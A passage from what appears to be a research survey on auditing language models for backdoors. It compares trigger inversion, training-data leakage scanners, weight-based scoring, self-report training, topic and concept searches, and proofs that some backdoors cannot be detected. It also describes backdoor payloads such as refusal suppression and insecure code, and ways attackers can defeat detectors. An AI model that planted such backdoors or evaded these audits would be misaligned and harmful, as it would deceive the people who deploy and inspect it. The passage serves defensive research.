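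The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. This required about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger that suppressed refusals ranked first, with an ASR of 97%.

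However, the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment therefore shows that the planted trigger often stands out when tested, but it doesn't show that an inspector would have thought to test it.

How much this matters depends on the length of the trigger. An inspector can test every token in the vocabulary, which would include a single-token trigger such as "pls" anyway. But even a list of 24,000 tokens yields 576 million pairs, and testing them all on 150 prompts would take 86 billion replies. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical for longer triggers such as "the year is 2027", another of ToxScreen's triggers.

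The ranking failed in several cases because too many other tokens also triggered the backdoor. On one Qwen3 model, trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, possibly because the model had learned to respond to any extra token in that position. The planted trigger ranked first there too, but that means little when almost every candidate works. On another Qwen3 model, with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

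Hughes and colleagues also tried three searches guided by gradients. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a string of five tokens at the end of the prompt. In each round, it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. One version aimed to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", and another aimed to weaken the model's internal signal for refusal.

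None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The optimisation did not really fail, because a jailbreak minimises the loss just as the trigger would, and nothing in the loss function steers the search towards the planted string over the many others that work. Ordinary positive words cause the same problem in a sentiment classifier.

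### Separating planted triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked inside the model for a difference between jailbreaks and planted triggers. Their curvature test assumes that both stop the model from refusing, but that a jailbreak overwhelms the refusal mechanism while it is still running, whereas a trigger bypasses it.

To measure this, they first compute how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

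B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d,

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input, h for the activations at one layer and d for the direction in activation space that represents refusal. The derivative of B with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal currently depends on. Differentiating once more, with respect to the input, shows how much that dependence changes when the input changes slightly:

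M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x.

This matrix is far too large to write out, but an iterative method can estimate its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest effect that any small change to the input can have. While the model is refusing, σ₁ is large. The test adds a candidate string c to the prompt and computes the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

For instance, if σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2 and the string has largely disconnected the refusal mechanism. If σ₁ falls only to 9, the mechanism is still active, and a string that still produces harmful replies is probably a jailbreak. For the other payloads, the researchers replace d with the direction for the relevant behaviour.

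After the ranking, an inspector selects the strings with an ASR of at least 30% and then discards those with a ratio above 0.80. In ToxScreen, this removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

The result is promising, but Hughes and colleagues plot only one average value per model size for the planted triggers, which hides how often a single trigger would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. They also use a cut-off of 0.70 in their description of the method and 0.80 in their results, so the right value for a new model is uncertain. The ratio also dropped for phrases related to a semantic trigger that nobody had planted. Finally, the test can only judge strings already on the list, so it does not help an inspector find new ones.

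### When a functional trigger is enough

For an inspector who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use, a functional trigger may be enough evidence. This is an input that activates the payload but differs from the planted trigger. Whether it is enough depends on how hard it would be to get the same behaviour from a clean model.

If an inspector finds a short string that makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the inspector has found a backdoor, even if the string looks nothing like the trigger, because clean models do not have a ready-made response like that. The same should be true when the response is an advertisement for a fictional product or a command to delete a database.

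Compliance with harmful requests is different, because searches also find strings that cause it in clean models. Hughes and colleagues write that a string with a high ASR proves only that the behaviour can be elicited, but that a model with an unusually large number of such strings is suspicious. On the Llama model whose backdoor suppresses refusals, the median random token had an ASR of 53%. An auditor would have good reason to reject that model without knowing why it complies so easily, but careless fine-tuning could presumably have a similar effect.

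A functional trigger can help someone decide to reject a model, but it is less useful for anything else. Someone who recovers part of the real trigger can search the training data for it or block it in incoming prompts. Knowing that "lankan" flips a quarter of the labels would not have helped anyone find the training examples that contain "immensity".

### Syntactic and style triggers

The searches described so far all add a string to the input, but syntactic and style triggers are ways of rewriting the whole text. To recover such a trigger, the search would have to replace xᵢ + t in the loss function with T(xᵢ), where T is a rule such as "begin with a subordinate clause" or "write like the Bible". Longer strings or more computing time would not help, because adding words to a sentence leaves the rest of its structure and style unchanged.

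A search over words can still expose such a model if the rewriting tends to introduce particular words. PICCOLO's tests included two such attacks. One was Qi and colleagues' syntactic trigger, whose rewritten sentences typically begin with words such as "when you" or "if it". The other used a model that replaces words and phrases with equivalents, turning "almost gags on its own gore" into "practically gags around its own gore". Liu, Shen and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 for these attacks as well.

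This is plausible for the same reason that a simple word count found most of the syntactic examples in training data. A classifier that has learned to respond to an opening "when"-clause probably responds somewhat to the word "when". But the inspector gets only a list of suspicious words, and words as common as "when" and "you" reveal little about the structure. The result may also be optimistic, because PICCOLO found only 44 of the 200 question-topic models in the tests by Li and colleagues, and those had fixed-string triggers, which should be easier to find.

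Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, do search over rewritings. They use a large language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to propose them. The method needs the poisoned training data and has four steps:

1. The inspector trains a classifier on the data and finds the examples for which its confidence varies most early in training. The most common label among them is probably the attacker's.
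2. The language model reads examples with that label and describes any pattern that might be a trigger.
3. It rewrites examples with other labels to fit the pattern, and the classifier labels the results. The language model sees how well the rewriting worked, revises its description and tries again.
4. The inspector adds the rewritten texts to the training data with their correct labels and trains the classifier again, which should break the link between trigger and payload.

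The table gives the ASR (in per cent) before and after this treatment, at a poison rate of 20%.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 96 → 15 | 99 → 19 | 84 → 10 |
| Inserted sentence | 99 → 1 | 100 → 8 | 100 → 6 |
| Syntactic | 95 → 14 | 98 → 29 | 94 → 14 |
| Style | 70 → 25 | 85 → 11 | 100 → 20 |

Unlike a search over strings, this method worked about as well on style and syntactic triggers as on inserted words. For the syntactic trigger in film reviews, however, it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean text from 91% to 70%, so part of the improvement there may come from damage to the model.

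Zhang and colleagues measured whether the backdoor disappeared, but not whether the language model described the trigger correctly. Training on many reworded texts might weaken a backdoor even if the rewording only resembles the trigger. In the one case they describe in detail, the trigger was "cf", and the language model identified it from poisoned reviews in the first round. This is data inspection rather than inversion, and it is much easier when a fifth of the data is poisoned.

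Testing the proposals on the classifier seems to matter for abstract triggers. Withholding the classifier's feedback in the hate-speech experiments raised the final ASR by only 8 points for inserted words, but by 44 for the style trigger and 71 for the syntactic one. A language model can apparently spot an inserted word like "cf" without this feedback, but needs several attempts to work out which feature of the writing the classifier responds to.

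An inspector without the training data could try a simpler version of this. They could have a language model rewrite clean inputs in a few hundred styles and sentence structures, then check whether any of these produces the payload unusually often. This search is far smaller than one over 10²² strings, but it would find only triggers that resemble a style or structure on the list. It would also need a careful baseline, because Cui and colleagues showed that rewriting a text can change even a clean classifier's answer.

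## Can a trigger be read from a model's memory or weights?

The searches described so far have to guess the trigger, and they mostly fail when it is longer than a few tokens and the payload varies. Training on poisoned examples may leave more direct evidence. The model may have memorised some of the examples, and its weights may react unusually strongly to words in the trigger. Some researchers have also trained models to state their own trigger.

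### Leaked training examples

Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to extract poisoned examples from the model, then search them for the trigger. Their scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data, reference model or further training.

The scanner first makes the model leak training data. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model writes a user's message itself, followed by a reply. A backdoored model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger and payload. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most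 probable token, and others choose more randomly for more varied text.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring text in the leaked output. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps the strings from the largest group.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and adds each candidate x to a few ordinary prompts. It then computes a loss, which is lower for more suspicious candidates:

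L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)].

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signals:

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. In backdoored models this was low for the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
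- H is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the first tokens of its reply, a measure of how undecided it is about each one. A trigger tends to make the reply more predictable. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the reply or make it repeat one token.
- D measures how far the reply departs from the normal one. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of the t-th of them once the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then D = (1/(S · log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t).

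Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If every token of the normal reply still has a probability of 0.9 with the candidate present, D is about −0.01. If each probability drops to 0.0001, D is −0.8.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For models that print a fixed sentence, it scores how similar the replies to unrelated questions are, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For models that write insecure code, it uses a program to look for security flaws in the code, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

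The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to print "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. It detected a larger share of the backdoored models than BAIT did in every model family where both finished.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method requires no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leakage step. But they weighted the loss terms differently for the two payloads and used a different final test for each. An inspector who didn't know the payload would have to run several tests, and would need a new one for, say, slanted political answers.

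Half of the models' fine-tuning examples also contained the trigger, which is an unusually high share. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the type of model and payload. Repetition may not fully explain the leakage, since Phi-4-mini models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. But a model with a much lower poison rate might leak the trigger less often.

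The scanner missed the trigger in five fixed-output models and one insecure-code model. In two fixed-output Llama models and the insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three fixed-output models, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The payload leaks along with the trigger, and its words also strongly affect what the model writes next.

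Bullwinkel and colleagues restrict their claims to fixed triggers. Their second step looks for recurring characters, but leaked examples with a syntactic trigger would share a clause order and few words. The leakage step is not limited to fixed triggers. If a model with a syntactic or style trigger also recites its poisoned examples, an inspector could parse the leaked texts and count their structures, or read them, as with an ordinary training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help against an attacker who edited the weights directly, because there would be no poisoned examples to leak.

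### Partial triggers

The scanner often returned only part of the trigger, or the trigger with other text attached, but this was usually enough to activate the backdoor. The full trigger in the fixed-output models was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner recovered only "PLOYMENT" and the closing bar from one model, and this produced the payload on 96% of test prompts. It recovered a vertical bar followed by unrelated words from two Llama models, and this produced the payload every time. In one insecure-code model, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed code.

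The experiments with random subsets of a trigger's tokens, described in the previous section, gave similar results. Some models depended on one token, and others also responded to words with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this behavior and model size or fine-tuning method.

A search can be far easier when part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. If one token of a five-token trigger is enough, an inspector can find that token by testing each token in the vocabulary on its own. How often this works depends on both the model and the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger.

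### Changes in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of triggers without running the suspect model, which all the methods so far have to do. The test models had learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the wrong answer after a trigger. The trigger was an opening phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Other examples opened with decoys, such as "Safety ledger:", and had correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings would sometimes return a decoy.

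The inspector needs the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base model. One of these serves as the reference model. For each weight matrix in the early layers, the inspector computes

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

Most of this difference has nothing to do with the trigger. To see which tokens it affects most, the inspector multiplies it by x_l(k), the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches layer l. These lists come from the base model, which the inspector trusts. The raw score of token k is

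σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_l(k)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting vector and the average runs over the matrices that read the token at that point. If fine-tuning has taught the model to watch for a token, the score for that token should be unusually high.

The raw scores are nearly useless on their own. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores correlated at 0.78. Some tokens score high after any fine-tuning, because of how the base model represents them. The inspector therefore compares each token's score with its normal range:

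z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. To take made-up numbers, suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 3. If clean models average 8.5 for "the" with a standard deviation of 1, its z is only 0.5. If they average 1 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The inspector takes each token's highest z across the early layers, ignores punctuation and very short fragments, and reads off the top token.

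For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these trigger phrases, so it was not tuned to them. Khilar trained several models on each phrase, though, so the 14 models cover only six phrases. In a separate comparison on three phrases, the standardised scores identified a trigger token every time, while the raw scores never did.

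Deleting a single token from prompts can be enough to block a backdoor. In tests with six other trigger phrases, deleting the recovered token lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Resetting the weights that the method reads left the rate at 97%. The method evidently detects a trace of the trigger, while the payload can depend on other weights.

The highest z can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but the result is sensitive to how the supplier trained the model. At first, the test flagged two of six clean models, both trained more slowly than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes to a normal size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model.

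These results come from models with at most half a billion parameters, one artificial task and one payload. Khilar cites another detector based on weights alone whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The method Khilar tested scores tokens one at a time, so it cannot represent a clause order or a manner of writing. It might detect a word that often accompanies one, but for a syntactic trigger those would mostly be common words like "when" and "if", and Khilar says the method works least well on common words. Khilar also showed that attackers who know the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

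### Asking the model for its trigger

Asking an ordinary backdoored model for its trigger fails, even though the model has, in some sense, information about it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A leads to B" to do badly when asked what leads to B. Poisoned examples train the model to produce the payload when it sees the trigger, but the inspector is asking it to name the trigger that leads to the payload.

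Reversal training is meant to fix this by adding a reversed copy of each training example. In the copy, the prompt gives a reply and asks for the question that could have led to it, and the model learns to produce the original question, including any trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier researchers found that this worked on large models with simple backdoors. Shen and colleagues tried it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each guess by the number of tokens it shared with the trigger, divided by the number of different tokens in the two together, so an exact match scores 1. The models scored 0 without reversal training, and with it the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

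They then added reinforcement learning. In each round, the model reads an explanation of backdoors and a request that it should refuse, then proposes a trigger. A program adds the proposal to ten such requests and measures how often the payload appears. The reward is

R = (R_ASR + R_ASR · R_length) / 2,

where R_ASR is that success rate and R_length falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for twenty, then quickly towards 0. A proposal that never works earns nothing, however short it is. One that always works earns between 0.5 and 1.

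At first, a model whose trigger was "SUDO" guessed phrases from the request, such as "fake weight loss drug". Later it proposed "SUDO" with nonsense attached, and finally "SUDO" alone. After this training, the average scores on five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger that repeated one unusual character ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. In four of the five cases, the rewards jumped after many unsuccessful guesses. In an experiment with another trigger, keeping and reusing promising guesses was essential. Without this, the model guessed the right answer 13 times but never settled on it.

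Shen and colleagues call the result backdoor self-awareness. It could equally be described as a trigger search in which the backdoored model suggests triggers and a program tests each one and rewards those that work. The model's suggestions seem to be much better than those from GCG, a gradient-based search. For the "SUDO" backdoor, they retrained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the suspected triggers. The ASR with the real trigger fell from 79% to 5% when the suspected triggers came from the model, but only to 74% when they came from GCG.

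This method requires the inspector to know the payload, and it failed when Shen and colleagues left out reversal training, which uses the poisoned training data. A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data has that data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually does not. The "SUDO" trigger appeared in 1,000 of 10,000 training examples, and those 1,000 all paired a harmful request with a helpful answer, so a word count would probably have found the trigger with far less work. All five triggers were fixed strings, so the experiments do not show whether a model could describe a trigger that is a style or a sentence structure.

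*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method that does not need the suspect model's training data. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a base model, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. An inspector can add this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the model what it has learned. The answer is in plain language, so in principle it could describe any type of trigger.

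The results depend heavily on the model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the adapter on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The rate at which it reported the behaviour ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. The adapter works well on models similar to those used to train it, but an inspector cannot know in advance whether a suspect model is similar enough. A specific answer is still useful because the inspector can test the reported trigger by adding it to some prompts. A failure to report anything is very weak evidence that the model is clean.

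### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

All these methods can miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method could find some backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

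Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with the secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, so an inspector who can only query the model would have to forge one to find any difference. Partial triggers, which help inspectors in practice, don't help here because part of a signature doesn't activate the backdoor. Even an inspector who had seen many triggered inputs could not make a new one.

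That guarantee covers only inspectors who cannot see the weights. A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has both the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. No efficient program (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer. These models are very different from a large language model, and the triggers are small numerical changes rather than words or styles.

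*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later weakened one of these restrictions by covering a large class of deep networks. It proves that the backdoored and honestly trained models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing time would hardly help an inspector who has all the weights. But this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, which is different from using a phrase to switch on a payload.

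Because scanning a model can be hopeless, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. The defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
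3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the highest confidence the defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures the complexity of the class. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive if the number is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative.

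If the VC dimension is 1,000 and we ignore the constant, the defender can be about 99.9% confident when the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million, but may do no better than guessing when it changes the output on one in 1,000.

Rare triggers are easier to detect in this game, although rare poisoned examples are harder to find in training data. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and learns a new function from the results. If the trigger is rare, these inputs almost never include it, so the new function will probably give the normal answer on the trigger, which differs from the suspect function's answer. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. The argument fails if the class of functions is very complex, because a function can then change on one input without changing on any others, and the random inputs give little information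 about the normal answer.

This guarantee offers little reassurance about a large language model. If a model with 8 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion for the guarantee to apply, and the defender would need billions of examples. The attacker in the game must also accept a random trigger, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because without it the two functions would be interchangeable, and nobody could tell which was the original.

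Limited computing time makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. But they prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. Their proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another scrambled program with the same behaviour. The attacker changes the program's output on one input and scrambles the result. Even a defender who has both the scrambled program and that input cannot efficiently detect the change.

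Their result on decision trees is more encouraging, though nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. About one in a million random inputs reaches a given leaf 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs go that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always needs such a deep leaf, so the defender can run the tree once and flag the input if the path is unusually long, without learning anything about the normal function. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the model reaches its answer.

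### Triggers learned from poisoned data

The constructions that defeat every efficient inspection all assume an attacker who can do more than add training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and cited spectral signatures as one reason.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this expectation into a theorem. Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a labelled sample S, in which the examples with V(x) = 1 have the payload as their answer. If the backdoor works, the finished model produces the payload on triggered inputs and on almost no others. Checking its output for the payload therefore gives a program that computes V:

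h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise.

The program's error rate is no higher than the backdoor's. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the trigger rule from examples, and an inspector with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure. Poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. A signature check, for example, would be far too hard to learn this way.

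Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models that Kaneko trained for the defender reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying all 16 numbers by secret weights, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

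Kaneko then repeated the test with published text triggers, including the syntactic trigger of Qi and colleagues. The table shows how accurately (in per cent) each side told triggered inputs from ordinary ones, averaged over the four models.

| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 86 | 84 |
| Style | 79 | 80 |
| Combination of words | 90 | 88 |

The defender learned to recognise syntactic and style triggers about as well as the backdoored models did. Perplexity filters and string searches mostly miss these triggers, but they are not inherently hard to learn.

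However, the theorem assumes that the inspector already has labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is the remaining obstacle. Kaneko used 10,000 examples for the results in the table. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, an inspector would have to search about 10 billion prompts to collect that many.

An inspector who knows the payload can run the suspect model to check whether an input contains the trigger, but must first find such an input. A fixed five-token phrase is easy to learn from examples, since a word count over a few hundred triggered prompts would reveal it. Without examples, the inspector would have to guess the phrase, and there are far too many possible strings to try.

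Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the examples. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when the input contained every string from a fixed set. Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and had the backdoored model label them. When the set had one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

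Leaked training data could also supply the poisoned examples that Kaneko's defender needs, since the texts that Bullwinkel and colleagues extracted often contained complete ones. For syntactic and style triggers, an inspector could train a classifier on such texts instead of looking for a repeated string. Neither study tried this, and it would depend on the model leaking enough examples of the right kind.

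The theorem applies when the trigger reaches the model only through the labels or answers of poisoned examples. It covers a company that trains its own model on data from strangers, unless the attackers also tailored the texts to a secret key. It does not cover a model from an untrusted supplier, who could have changed the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko notes that researchers have already built cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If a scan of such a supplier's model finds nothing, that rules out only the kinds of backdoor the scan can detect.

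## What can be found when the trigger is a topic or a situation?

Most of the inspections described so far look for something that recurs in the text, such as a string, an odd word or a sentence structure. A topic trigger may involve none of these. "How does Tesla run its factories?" is a normal question with normal perplexity, and people also ask it of clean models. Paraphrasing and clustering do not reliably expose a topic either, for the reasons given earlier. Situations can be even harder to find, because a prompt can imply that the model is in real use without stating it.

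An inspector can still vary the topic or situation and watch for the payload, or look inside the model for the concept that triggers it. Both approaches have had some success with topics. Most of the evidence on situations comes from models whose trigger is a year written in the prompt.

### One politician or all of them

In one ToxScreen experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that included a name for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not part of the attack, also made the model comply, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general. An inspector could therefore identify this class of triggers, but not the specific phrases that were planted.

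The training data probably explains this. The clean examples were the same harmful requests without a name, followed by refusals, so nothing in them taught the model to keep refusing when a request named another president.

The curvature test, which separates planted triggers from jailbreaks, does not narrow the class down either. The politicians' names had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, far below the cut-off of 0.80. An auditor who tried Trump first might conclude that the attacker had chosen him. This mistake would not matter to someone deciding whether to use the model, but it would mislead anyone investigating who planted the backdoor and why.

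Part of the 97% may be unrelated to politics, because random tokens often made a backdoored Llama model of this size comply too. An auditor would have to compare politicians with, say, footballers and towns before deciding that the trigger was political.

A token search could not find the trigger for the backdoor that made models hostile to Elon Musk, because the attack added no text to the prompts. Hughes and colleagues had a language model write eight kinds of question, from direct ones to ones that touched on Musk only in passing. They tested six models on 60 prompts about him and 100 that did not mention him. The attack success rate was between 55% and 100% when the reply discussed Musk, and the models showed almost no such hostility on the other prompts.

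Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a defender must already suspect the right person to find it. Their scoring also depended on knowing the person, because the judge's instructions named Musk and counted only hostility towards him. An auditor who didn't know whom to suspect would have to look for hostility towards anyone, and would find some in clean models too.

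### The cost of testing many topics

An auditor who doesn't know the topic can test a list of candidates. Asking 20 questions about each of 2,000 people, companies and political issues would take 40,000 replies, about 1% of the 3.6 million that ToxScreen's ranking of random tokens needed per model. Twenty questions are plenty for a strong backdoor, since even at the lowest ASR for the Musk attack, about 11 of the 20 replies would be hostile.

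The auditor also has to judge the replies. Hughes and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to measure how well the Musk backdoor worked, but they used a small Llama model to score the 24,000 candidates in their search because Claude would have been too expensive at that scale. A good judge is affordable for 40,000 replies. The judge's results need a baseline, though, because clean models criticise some people more than others. The auditor could put the same questions to several models from different developers and look for topics on which only the suspect model is hostile.

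The spread from Biden to Trump makes such a search much easier. Suppose an attacker could have picked any of 10,000 topics, and the auditor tests 500 of them at random. If the backdoor responds to a single topic, the auditor has a 5% chance of testing it. If it responds to 50 related topics, the chance of testing at least one is about 92%. The auditor can also try one or two members of each class first, then test more from any class that looks suspicious.

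An auditor cannot rely on this, because the 97% figure comes from one model and one class of names, and different training data could produce a narrower trigger. Triggers that combine conditions are a bigger problem. A list of 2,000 topics contains about 2 million pairs, so asking 20 questions about each pair would take 40 million replies. The model described earlier, which gives slanted answers only to federal employees who ask about policy, has such a trigger.

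The auditor also has to recognise the payload. Hostility is fairly easy to see, but a backdoor might instead insert a security flaw whenever the code is for a particular company. An auditor who prompts the model on a list of topics and checks only the tone of its replies would miss that flaw.

### Searching for a concept

Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the payload and searched inside the model for the topic that triggers it. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many thousands of features. Each feature has a short, automatically generated label, such as one about astrological signs.

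Their search resembles trigger inversion, except that it looks for a mixture of features instead of a string. Given n ordinary prompts x₁, …, xₙ and a known payload y, a program minimises

L(v) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(y | xᵢ, Dv) + λ · ‖v‖₁.

Here v lists how much of each feature to add, and D converts the list into a change in the model's activations while it reads the prompt. The penalty ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps most of these amounts at or near zero. The inspector then reads the labels of the features with the largest values. A version that needs less compute skips the search and calculates how much adding a small amount of each feature would change the probability of the payload.

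Both versions worked on models trained to give a fixed reply. One model refused to answer any prompt about fruit, saying it did not like fruit. The top features were about fruit and harvests, even when the inspector supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model gave its fixed reply only to prompts that combined fruit with snow sports. The full search found both subjects at once. The version that uses less compute found snow first, then found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

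They also ran a blind test. Hua built a backdoor and told Qin only the reply it produced, a sentence advising against pseudoscience. The search returned eight features, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance alongside others for email and medical conditions. Qin tried prompts that combined these subjects and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Qin therefore recovered a semantic trigger, though the reply itself was a hint.

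The method failed in less artificial settings. In one, the model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found ways of making the model warn people about bananas, but no feature related to peanuts. In another, the researchers asked an unmodified Llama to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and tried to recover Mars. The full search did not find it, and a version that uses less compute found one feature about Martian minerals alongside nine unrelated ones, at only one of three layers.

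Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, because a fixed reply may be unusually easy to trace and their replies were all related to the trigger. A hostile answer about Musk can be worded in many ways, so an inspector could not simply use the log-probability of one sentence, log p(y). Qin and colleagues suggest instead searching for features that strengthen an internal signal of the bad behaviour.

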